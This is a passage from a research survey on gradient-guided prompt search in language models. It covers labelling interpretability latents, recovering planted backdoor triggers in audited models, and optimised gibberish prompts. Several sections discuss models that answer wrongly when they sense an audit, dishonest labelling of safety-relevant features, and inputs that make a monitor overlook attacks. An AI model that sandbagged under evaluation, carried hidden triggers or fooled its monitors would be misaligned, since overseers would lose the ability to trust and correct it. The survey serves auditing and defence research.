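$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big[f_t \log m_t + (1-f_t)\log(1-m_t)\big] \;-\; \lambda_{\text{ent}} \sum_i p_i \log p_i \;+\; \lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

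The first part penalises wrong predictions. If the feature is active on "fox" and the label "animal" gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, that word contributes 0.11. If the label "number" gives "yes" a probability of 0.05, it contributes 3.0. The middle part is the entropy of the blend, which is 0.69 for an even mixture of "animal" and "rabbit" and 0 for a single token, so it pushes the search towards a single word. The last part compares the blend with $q$, the model's prediction for the token at the label's position, and penalises words that would be unlikely there.

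The method found suitable labels for four features: "animal", "number", the Chinese word for "Chinese", and "mamm" for mammals. "Mamm" is only a fragment, even though the vocabulary has a token for "mammals". The search converged in about 280 to 500 steps for the three features whose timing the paper reports.

When the sentences contained few animals other than mammals, the method returned the label "animal" instead of one for mammals. Half the words in every training batch activated the feature, so those were all mammals. If 2% of the remaining words were other animals, the label "animal" would be wrong on only 1% of the batch. Adding more animals that weren't mammals fixed the problem. The method also failed on a feature for palindromes, because Llama could not recognise palindromes even when the researchers supplied the correct label.

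All of these features were artificial. Schulz and Fallows marked the active words themselves and tuned the settings for each case, so the experiments don't show whether the method works on real SAE latents, many of which need more than one word to describe. The method also needs a separate optimisation for every feature.

They suggest that the method might be worth the computation when the language model that labels latents may not be trustworthy. Developers commonly ask a language model to write these labels, and a model with goals of its own could deliberately write poor ones for the latents that matter to safety. Gradient descent would propose the labels instead. But the method still relies on a language model to judge each word, and a model that answered dishonestly could lead the search to a bad label.

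### Agents, circuits and effects on output

Agents built on language models now offer another way to search. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several explanations of a latent, tests them on the SAE and uses the activations to refine them. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the agent instead starts with a concept and has to find the matching latent. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own in each request and receives the activations they produce.

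These agents have the feedback that GPT-4o lacked when Graham and colleagues used it as a baseline, and current models are considerably more capable than GPT-4o. EPO's 97.3% win rate over that baseline is therefore a poor guide to how gradient search would compare with such an agent. An agent might do well on a latent with a recognisable theme but badly on one that responds to an odd fragment of a word. Gradient search can shortlist such a fragment without anyone having to think of it.

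Cardoso and colleagues leave larger models and circuits (groups of components that work together) to future work. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies connections within attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but still takes its examples from a dataset. The researchers score pairs of tokens in 10,000 texts by how strongly they drive a connection, and a language model then describes the pattern in the top examples. A gradient search could maximise the same score, but it would face the same difficulty as with "gir" and "affe", because the connection would become strong only once both tokens were right.

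Searching for activating text also doesn't reveal how a latent affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* finds that descriptions based on activating inputs often fail to capture this effect. *From Input to Output* (2026) illustrates the difference with a latent that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but, when amplified, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Even a perfect search for activating text would miss this effect. To find it, a researcher has to change the latent's activation and compare what the model writes.

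## Recovering hidden triggers in audited models

An auditor may know or suspect that a model misbehaves under some condition without knowing what that condition is. For example, a model might deliberately answer questions wrongly whenever its prompt suggests that someone is testing it. To evaluate auditing methods, researchers train models to change their behaviour when the prompt contains a chosen input, called the backdoor trigger, then check whether a method can recover the trigger.

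Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, describe the general problem of starting from a context in which a model behaves well and finding a related one in which it would behave badly. Such a context is easy to confirm once found, even if finding it requires access to the model's internals. An auditor could use this kind of search to check a model that monitors other models, by looking for inputs that make it overlook an attack. Their list of promising approaches includes optimising text to activate an internal feature, as Thompson and colleagues did, but they say none of these approaches works yet.

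A successful search can also mislead, because enough optimisation can make most models, including those with no hidden tendencies, produce almost any output. A commenter on the post cites an estimate that freely choosing one embedding vector is enough to dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Real tokens give less control, but the objection still applies. Irving and colleagues believe that auditors can meaningfully separate bad contexts from jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get past a model's safeguards, but they don't have a definition that separates the two.

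### Searching for the prompt and the output together

GCG needs a target text, and an auditor may only be able to describe the kind of output that would be worrying. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA for this situation. It searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together, by maximising

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x).$$

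The function $\phi$ scores how well the prompt and output fit the auditor's description, such as a French prompt with an English output. Without the second term, the search could return any French prompt and any English output, even if the model would never continue the prompt with that output.

ARCA changes one position at a time, in either the prompt or the output. Like AutoPrompt, it shortlists tokens for that position and tests them exactly. But the usual gradient estimate doesn't work for output tokens. Changing an output token affects the probability of that token and of the later ones, while the gradient with respect to its embedding reflects only the later ones, so for the last output token the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ is zero. A single forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position, so ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly and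 uses the gradient only to estimate the effect on later tokens.

ARCA also takes its gradients at several places. It puts $m$ random tokens at the position in turn, computes the gradient $g_j$ for each, and ranks a possible replacement $v$ by

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_v \cdot g_j.$$

Jones and colleagues suggest that the average gradient is less noisy than the gradient at one token and describes the whole vocabulary better. ARCA still needs the exact tests. In the earlier worked example, averaging the gradients at all four replacement tokens would again rank "bridge" first.

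When the output is fixed, the exact term doesn't affect the ranking, so the averaging can be judged separately. For each of the 100 US senators, Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that contained no token from the senator's name but that GPT-2 Large would complete with it. ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. When prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, ARCA's rate fell to 55% and AutoPrompt's to 30%.

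The joint search matters when the auditor can't specify the exact output. To find French or German prompts that GPT-2 continues in English, Jones and colleagues used FastText, a language-identification model, to estimate how likely each token was to belong to each language. They added up the log-probabilities that the prompt tokens were French or German and that the output tokens were English. ARCA found such pairs, but AutoPrompt found none. For example, GPT-2 continued the French prompt "lieu chef tenant axe" with "to the head".

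All four words are also English words, so the model may have continued an odd English phrase in English. The objective scores each token separately and can't detect this. The German prompt "von dem tore Derich", which GPT-2 continued with "from the ground and", is a more convincing case. ARCA's searches also ran on ordinary models, so nobody knows how many other prompts of this kind they missed.

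### Ten models with known triggers

ContextBench avoids that difficulty because Graham and colleagues know the triggers of its ten backdoored models. Three respond to a password of one, two or three tokens, made up of ordinary words about a flower. The researchers trained these three by fine-tuning a small Gemma 2 model on multiple-choice science questions. They added the trigger to half the questions and replaced the correct answers to those with wrong ones. A fourth model gives wrong answers when a system log indicates an audit. A fifth, built by other researchers, writes a fixed hostile sentence when it sees news headlines from 2023. The other five drop their safeguards when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

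The search uses a known behaviour to look for an unknown trigger. For the models that answer wrongly, it maximises the logits of wrong answers. Each run started from the same friendly greeting and lasted 50 iterations, because longer runs brought no further benefit.

| Trigger | Measure | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password | Texts containing it | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | Texts containing it | 0% | 0% |
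| Three-token password | Texts containing it | 0% | 0% |
| Sign of an audit | Texts that pass for real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| Headline from 2023 | Resemblance, from 0 to 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

EPO also failed to recover the multi-token passwords of the models that drop their safeguards.

The one-token rates come from about 50 texts per method, so EPO succeeded two or three times and GCG once, which is too few to rank the methods. An auditor who repeated the search in 50 independent runs, each with a 5.1% chance of success, would have about a 93% chance of finding the password. But an auditor who suspected a one-token password wouldn't need gradients, because trying every token in Gemma 2's vocabulary on a question takes about as many forward passes as a single GCG run at its original settings, though trying every pair of tokens would take about 65 billion passes.

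EPO recovered parts of the date trigger but did not find a plausible headline. Its texts mentioned the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and AI chips, and a single such token was sometimes enough to produce the hostile sentence. Some texts mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid, a phrase absent from the headlines used in training, so the model had apparently learned to respond to recent news in general.

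The score for the audit trigger was zero partly because the test was strict. GPT-4o had to pick out one optimised text from among three real triggers, and it did so every time. Any unnatural text would fail this test, even one that clearly referred to an audit. Graham and colleagues suspect that the search also worked poorly, because this trigger needs several tokens that complement each other.

### Why half a password doesn't help

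Suppose a model replies in French whenever its prompt contains the two-token password "copper lantern", and the search tries to make "bonjour" the first word of the reply. The results for two neighbouring positions might be:

| Tokens in the prompt | Probability of "bonjour" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "morning chair" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| "copper chair" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| "morning lantern" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
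| "copper lantern" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Unlike in the "giraffe" example, where each half changed the activation, neither half alone changes the loss here. "Copper" therefore reaches the shortlist only by chance, and if GCG inserts it, the next iteration can replace it.

A small partial effect would change this. If "copper" alone raised the probability to 0.01, the loss would fall to 4.6, and the search would keep the token and look for the next one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying every token at one position and then at the other takes 64,000 tests, while trying every pair takes about a billion.

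*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about how a model can come to ignore fragments of a trigger. It examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers used pre-training to plant a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that switches the output from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, attention heads process the tokens in order and combine them into one representation at the last position. If the later layers respond to that representation, the model may ignore a prompt with only some of the tokens because the prompt never produces it.

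Other models do respond to fragments of their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write a fixed sentence after a five-token trigger, then tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. A Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters responded to single tokens about half the time, and one punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear relationship between sensitivity and model size.

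Gradient search therefore won't necessarily fail on every backdoor as it did on two-token passwords. It has a better chance if the model responds to fragments of the trigger, but an auditor can't know in advance whether the suspect model does. Someone who wants to hide a trigger can also remove the fragments' effect by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) include such inputs when training their own backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

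### Producing the behaviour without the trigger

The loss measures only the behaviour, so the search can find texts other than the trigger that cause it. When Graham and colleagues searched for text that would produce wrong answers, EPO sometimes put a new question before the real one, and the model answered the new question instead. In other runs, it changed the task with a prefix such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". It also found an unrelated phrase about Japanese women that caused wrong answers for no apparent reason. On average, the texts from EPO and GCG lowered the password models' accuracy, but less than the real triggers did and less consistently.

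A prefix that changes the question would probably confuse a model without a backdoor too, so finding one is weak evidence that the suspect model has a backdoor. An unexpected phrase may be more informative. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models misbehave. If such a phrase causes misbehavior only in the suspect model, it can reveal the backdoor even though it isn't the trigger.

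An auditor with a clean version of the model can make that comparison directly by running the same text on both. The search could also maximise the difference between the two models' responses. This would rule out text that confuses both models, but each half of "copper lantern" would still have no effect on its own.

### Giving the search a better target

To search for the audit trigger, Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on examples from the backdoor's training data. The probe is a direction $v$ in activation space, chosen so that $r \cdot v$ is high for prompts with the trigger and low for the others. EPO maximised $r \cdot v$ instead of the logits of wrong answers. The resulting texts were much closer to real triggers and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

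The probe probably made the difference because it can reward partial progress. A prompt that mentions a log or an evaluation may raise $r \cdot v$ a little, even if it doesn't change the model's answers, so the search can add the other parts one token at a time. EPO could find text that worked, and its earlier failure was largely due to the target it was optimizing.

But an auditor normally has no examples of the trigger to train the probe on. Someone who had them could paste one into a prompt and see the behaviour without searching. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a sign of being audited could write prompts that suggest an audit, train a probe on those, and see whether text that maximises the probe's output changes the model's answers. This would only test a guess the auditor had already made.

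Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to find a suitable direction from the behaviour alone. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when the prompt involved a particular topic. Their simplest method resembles GCG's shortlisting, but with SAE latents instead of tokens. They compute the gradient of the loss for the fixed reply with respect to the model's activations, and average it over ordinary prompts to get $\bar{g}$. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, then $d_i \cdot \bar{g}$ estimates how the loss would change if that latent became slightly more active.

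A second method learns a whole combination of latents. It adds the combination to the activations and adjusts it to make the reply more likely:

$$\min_z \; L(Dz) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The columns of $D$ are the latents' directions, $z_i$ is the amount of latent $i$ to add, and $L$ is the loss for the fixed reply. The penalty keeps most amounts near zero, so the researcher has only a few latents to interpret.

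One of the models replied to 96% of prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and to 1% of other prompts. The first method found latents for snow, then found latents for fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The second method found both in one step, among its top three latents. It adjusts all the amounts together, so it doesn't need each topic to trigger a reply by itself.

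In a blind test, one researcher trained a model to give a fixed reply to a hidden trigger, and another, who knew only the reply, tried to find the trigger. The second method gave him a short list of latents, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance. He wrote prompts with different combinations of these themes, saw which ones produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic language.

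Neither method worked in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers trained Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. The second method found directions that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their main latents concerned peanuts. It also failed to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in the ordinary model. As with text, many directions can produce a behaviour without being its usual cause. The toy models were easier partly because their fixed replies contained clues to the trigger, although "I won't answer" was enough to recover fruit as the trigger. Qin and colleagues consider the positive results weak evidence and have stopped this work.

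The search target also doesn't have to specify the behaviour that a trigger causes. *Patronus* (2025) uses HotFlip to look for triggers in pre-trained models by comparing how a model represents different texts that contain the same candidate, on the assumption that a trigger makes the representations of unrelated texts similar. *Patronus* also notes that "heterogenous" splits into four tokens, so even a one-word trigger can give the search no signal when only some of its tokens are correct.

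### Narrowing the search first

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the full vocabulary of a modern language model infeasible. Their scanner instead gets candidate triggers from text the model has memorized. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Backdoored models prompted this way often reproduce their training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in the output and tests them for three signs of a trigger: the phrase receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, it makes the model's output more predictable, and it changes that output substantially.

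This avoids the problem with "copper lantern", because the scanner recovers the whole password at once. It also needs no gradients and no knowledge of the behaviour. AI News reports in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a method with a 20% false-alarm rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time. The scanner depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

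Candidates can also come from the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model with clean fine-tuned models and ranks tokens by how much they stand out in the weight changes. On four models with 355 to 494 million parameters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 15 runs of the method's best version. A simpler version, the only one tried on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, failed in all three runs.

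Knowing even one token of a password would make the search much shorter. If an auditor knew that a two-token password contained "copper", trying every Gemma 2 token before and after it would take about 512,000 tests, compared with 65 billion to try every pair.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger's general subject. They train a second model to match the audited model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measure where the two still differ. The second model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large for the trigger and for related text. They ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored the top ten, with a score of 1 if the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

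The researchers had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, so the scores may be higher than an auditor with a generic set of prompts would get. The method can only rank prompts that somebody has already written, whereas a gradient search could build new text that maximises the difference between the two models. Related words might guide this search towards a trigger with a subject, such as admiration for Harry Potter in one of these models, but an arbitrary password has no related words to guide it.

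### Comparison with prompting

A language model can also propose triggers. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), it suggests a trigger, receives feedback on how much the suggestion affected the suspect model's loss, and tries again. It recovered the trigger "cf" in a conversation of 3,607 tokens. Researchers often use "cf" as a test trigger, so the language model may have suggested it because it appeared in its training data. An unusual password would be a harder test. If fragments of the password have no effect, the feedback can't guide the search toward the full password, and GCG's loss has the same problem.

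Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of auditing tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 different tools for identifying the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAEs helped little.

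None of the 13 tool configurations included a gradient-guided search for prompts, so *AuditBench* doesn't show how well EPO would have worked. The task also differs because the agent has to discover the behaviour, whereas researchers need to know the behaviour before they can define a loss for EPO or GCG. Many of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, which favours asking varied questions over searching for one exact phrase.

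The SAE tool was also limited to latents active on 50 generic prompts, so it would miss a latent that activates only when a trigger is present. An auditor who already had a suspicious latent could use EPO to find text that activates it, then check whether that text changes the model's behaviour. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful evidence in isolation often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little or couldn't separate relevant results from noise.

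## Optimised gibberish as evidence of how models read

Optimised prompts often look like nonsense, yet they can steer a model better than a clear instruction. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) used AutoPrompt to find tokens that make OPT-1.3B, an open language model, name the continent a place belongs to. Adding "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name worked better than adding "belongs to the continent of". Across 24 fact-retrieval tasks, AutoPrompt's prompts averaged 46.1% accuracy and human-written ones 28.8%. Their average perplexities were about 30,000 and 400 respectively. AutoPrompt had about 1,000 training examples per task, so part of its advantage may come from tokens that simply favour common answers.

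Results like this may mean that optimised prompts exploit accidents of one model's weights, in which case they reveal little about how models read in general. Or the prompts may use regularities that many models learn from text and that people don't notice.

The prompts' odd appearance is weak evidence for either, because nearly all token sequences look odd. If ordinary text has a cross-entropy of 3.7 per token, as Thompson and colleagues measured for short excerpts, then roughly $e^{20 \times 3.7}$, or $10^{32}$, of the approximately $10^{90}$ possible 20-token sequences are ordinary text. A search with no preference for fluency is therefore very unlikely to end on a sentence, even in a model that responds well to sentences. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports a related effect in small models that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Researchers could score every possible prompt for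 these models, and many were almost as good as the best one. The model's specific response to the sequence that the search happens to find still needs explaining.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested whether a garbled prompt can reproduce the whole effect of a natural one. Any prompt gives a model a probability distribution over continuations. They searched for a second prompt with nearly the same distribution, which they called an evil twin, and measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p^*$ is the original prompt, $p$ the candidate twin and $y$ a continuation, the divergence is

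$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big].$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. There are too many continuations to compute it exactly, so the researchers sampled $n$ of them from the original prompt and took the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid p^*) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid p).$$

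The first sum doesn't depend on $p$, so minimising the estimated divergence is the same as maximising the second sum, the log-likelihood of the sampled continuations. With the sign reversed, this is GCG's usual loss averaged over $n$ target texts, and computing it doesn't require knowing the original prompt.

Suppose the original prompt is "Name a fruit", the model answers "apple" with probability 0.6 and "pear" with probability 0.4, and ten samples contain six apples and four pears. Two possible twins might compare as follows:

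| Prompt | Probability of "apple" | Probability of "pear" | Log-likelihood of the samples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | −6.73 | 0 |
| Twin A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −8.97 | 0.22 |
| Twin B | 0.9 | 0.05 | −12.62 | 0.59 |

Twin B makes the most common answer even more likely, but it is the worse match because it rarely produces "pear".

Melamed and colleagues searched for twins of 100 instructions in Vicuna-7B, using 100 sampled continuations of each. As a baseline, GPT-4 read the continuations and guessed the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", it guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original, compared with 4.4 for a garbled string that included "of stars". GCG improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions when it started from that guess, and for 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.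 Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse for 70%.

A person would consider GPT-4's guess about star formation a good paraphrase. The divergence is a stricter measure because it adds up small differences in wording over the whole continuation. A low value therefore shows that two prompts lead to similar text, which is a narrower property than having the same meaning.

Many twins contain recognisable words. A search that starts from a readable guess may keep some of its words, but searches from arbitrary tokens also find related words. For "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening", one search from arbitrary tokens produced a string containing "differences", "active" and "usual". That twin was a poorer match than GPT-4's guess (13.5 versus 5.3), but the search had found "usual", a synonym for "regular", using only the continuations.

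Word order matters for the twins in some models and hardly at all in others. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each prompt and measured how much the output distribution changed. In seven Pythia models, shuffling had a larger effect on the natural prompt than on its twin in practically every pair, so these twins work largely like unordered lists of words. The same was true of 97% of pairs in Phi-2 but only 25% in Mistral-7B, where the twins do depend on word order.

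### Which tokens the prompts contain

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied the composition of such twins more closely. They used 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and 1,200 natural prompts from four datasets. They ran GCG for up to 500 steps per prompt, stopping early if the divergence fell to 5. They kept twins with a divergence of at most 10, which left between 532 and 1,156 twins per model.

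Because word fragments are hard to interpret, they also trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with whole words as tokens. They found 2,043 twins for this model. The twin for "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." was 20 tokens long and included "display", "colours", "page" and "show", along with "mitten" and "pear".

To find out which tokens mattered, they removed each one in turn and measured the divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. These were the three most influential tokens in the example:

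| Prompt | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "." (17.82) | "Bob" (1.07) | "picture" (0.94) |
| Twin | "!" (14.04) | "Timothy" (2.55) | "Pete" (0.70) |

One token usually had a much larger effect than the others. In the base models, which have had no training as chatbots, it was most often a punctuation mark. In the rest of the ranking, nouns were the largest group. The pattern was much the same in natural prompts, so it isn't specific to gibberish. Final punctuation probably matters because, without it, the model has to finish the current sentence before starting the next, which changes nearly every continuation.

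These results seem to conflict with the 2023 study, in which Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed a twin's output more than a natural prompt's, so they rejected the idea that a few related words produce the whole effect and the rest is padding. But their test often didn't replace the final token, and inserting a strange marker may disrupt a prompt more than deleting a token does. They also compared twins with natural prompts, whereas the 2025 ranking compares tokens within a prompt, so a twin can depend mostly on its last token and still be more sensitive than a natural prompt to changes at other positions.

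Twins also contain rarer tokens than natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues checked this in 2025 for the two models whose training data they had, the TinyStories model and Pythia-1.4B. They also calculated a normalised entropy, which is 1 if a set of prompts uses all its different tokens equally often. In the TinyStories model it was 0.90 for twins and 0.71 for natural prompts, and in Pythia it was 0.93 for twins and 0.80 for natural prompts.

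They suggest that rare tokens may give the search a stronger signal because models have had too little training on them. The search procedure could also explain much of the difference. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and GCG draws uniformly from its shortlists, so it would tend to insert rare tokens even if the model responded no more strongly to them. Checking whether the influential tokens are rarer than the others would help separate these explanations.

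### Different activations, similar output

At each layer, Melamed and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small number of activations at the last token, and it separated twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. The classifier may partly detect which token comes last, since twins often end in unusual punctuation. Surprisingly, it did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones. This baseline is hard to interpret, because random prompts should be at least as easy to recognise as twins.

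The researchers then set the most distinctive activations to zero and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In most layers this affected both kinds of prompt about equally, although they had expected it to damage the twins more. The activations that identify a twin are therefore not ones that only twins depend on.

They also converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. In chat-trained models, the predictions for a twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they differed more from the start. The final agreement occurs because the researchers kept only twins with similar output, so the more informative finding is how late it arises.

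Kervadec and colleagues found a larger separation in two OPT models. They compared the feedforward neurons activated by three kinds of prompt: human prompts, AutoPrompt's prompts, and continuous prompts, which are freely optimised vectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between different kinds. In OPT-1.3B, human prompts that activated similar neurons tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.13 between human prompts and AutoPrompt's, so the model can reach the same answer through rather different neurons.

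They then looked for words that activate the neurons typical of each kind. The neurons typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words. In the smaller model, the neurons typical of AutoPrompt's prompts often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". The researchers therefore suggested that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic circuit. The evidence for AutoPrompt comes from just four neurons in each model, although looser selection criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, those neurons also responded to more ordinary words.

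### Which texts gibberish can produce

If a search could make a model write anything at all, optimised prompts would reveal little about what the model has learned. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested this by running GCG for 1,000 iterations on 20-token prompts. Their targets included 200 texts from each of three everyday sources. The table shows how often the model's reply contained the exact target:

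| Target texts | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentences of Wikipedia articles | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| First sentences of company emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

Success rates were much lower for longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, the rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on the smaller Llama model, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it fell below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama's rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

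The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a string of random tokens. It also did better on sources whose texts were more predictable to the models, though Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend among individual texts. Gibberish therefore seems to work mainly by selecting text to which the model already assigns a relatively high probability.

The prompts contained an average of only about two tokens from the target, and those with more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Some of the other tokens indicated the target's source. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", though neither appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". One successful prompt for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". A person could guess the kind of text from these clues,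 but not the exact sentence.

Whether the model produces the exact target sentence depends on small details of the prompt. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of successful prompts fail, and removing all the punctuation made 97% of those for the Llama models fail. But a reply counts as a failure if even one word changes, so these figures don't show how much of the meaning survived. In one unsuccessful search, the target sentence described *Moskva* as an album by the pop group Glukoza. Vicuna began its reply with the right title and the phrase "second and final studio album", then named a different Russian band.

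Cherepanova and Zou also compared the gibberish with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. For Wikipedia targets in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the target's cross-entropy was 0.60 after gibberish and 1.9 after the request. In Vicuna-7B, the request did better, with 0.09 against 0.26 for gibberish. The Llama result doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands gibberish better than English, because chat models often open with a polite phrase, which would make an exact repetition less likely.

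### Strings that other models can read

If a prompt works only because of one model's peculiarities, it should fail on others. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 judged that the replies faithfully answered the original instruction in 75% of cases for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. These searches had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so words left over from those guesses may explain much of the transfer.

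Their experiment on Pythia models avoids this problem because the searches started from arbitrary tokens. They conclude that twins from large models transfer well to small ones, while twins from small models transfer poorly to large ones. Twins optimised for the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while twins optimised for the larger model had 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. However, the conclusion depends on the comparison used, because divergences are higher on the larger model even for twins optimised for it. Compared with twins optimised for the model being tested, those from the smallest model had 44% higher divergence on the largest, and those from the largest had 35% higher divergence on the smallest. By that measure, transfer is almost equally good in both directions.

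Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, designed a search for strings that several models can read. It starts with a sentence $S$ and looks for a garbled version $x$ from which the models can reconstruct it:

$$\max_x \sum_M \sum_t \log P_M(S \mid x, t).$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models and $t$ over instructions, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The two models in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, have different tokenisers, so the search generates candidates separately from each model's gradient and converts them to text. It keeps the candidate with the best total score across both models.

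The researchers garbled 100 short statements about invented people and companies and the facts from 100 easy maths problems, then asked questions in ordinary English. They also tested the search's starting point, the original words in random order with some exclamation marks added. The other models were two versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Form of the text | Statements, search models | Statements, other models | Maths, search models | Maths, other models |
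|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimised | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

Optimisation raised accuracy on models not used in the search by 26 percentage points for the statements and 27 for the maths. The search had therefore found something that separately trained models can use.

But the strings retain many of the original words, and performance was much worse when the researchers started without those words and excluded them from the search. In the published strings, names and numbers remain legible among code symbols and fragments of other languages, so the models may be reading a damaged version of the original message rather than a language of their own. Tests that removed one token at a time support this view. In Llama 3 8B, the tokens from the original sentence usually mattered more than the rest.

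Training models on the strings gives weaker evidence, because models can learn a lot from the answers alone. Duan and colleagues trained three base models on 1,000 instructions with normal answers, using either garbled or natural instructions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons, an average of 49.7%, though the paper's main text gives 48.8%. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% after training with either kind of instruction and 58.2% with the instructions left blank. The difference was larger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

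A more direct test is to train models on the strings and see whether they learn to read them. Four models solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled maths problems after training on garbled ones, compared with 20.6% after training on natural ones. The strings therefore have patterns in common, although some of these may come from the search procedure, which, for example, tends to scatter symbols among the words.

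### Accident or regularity

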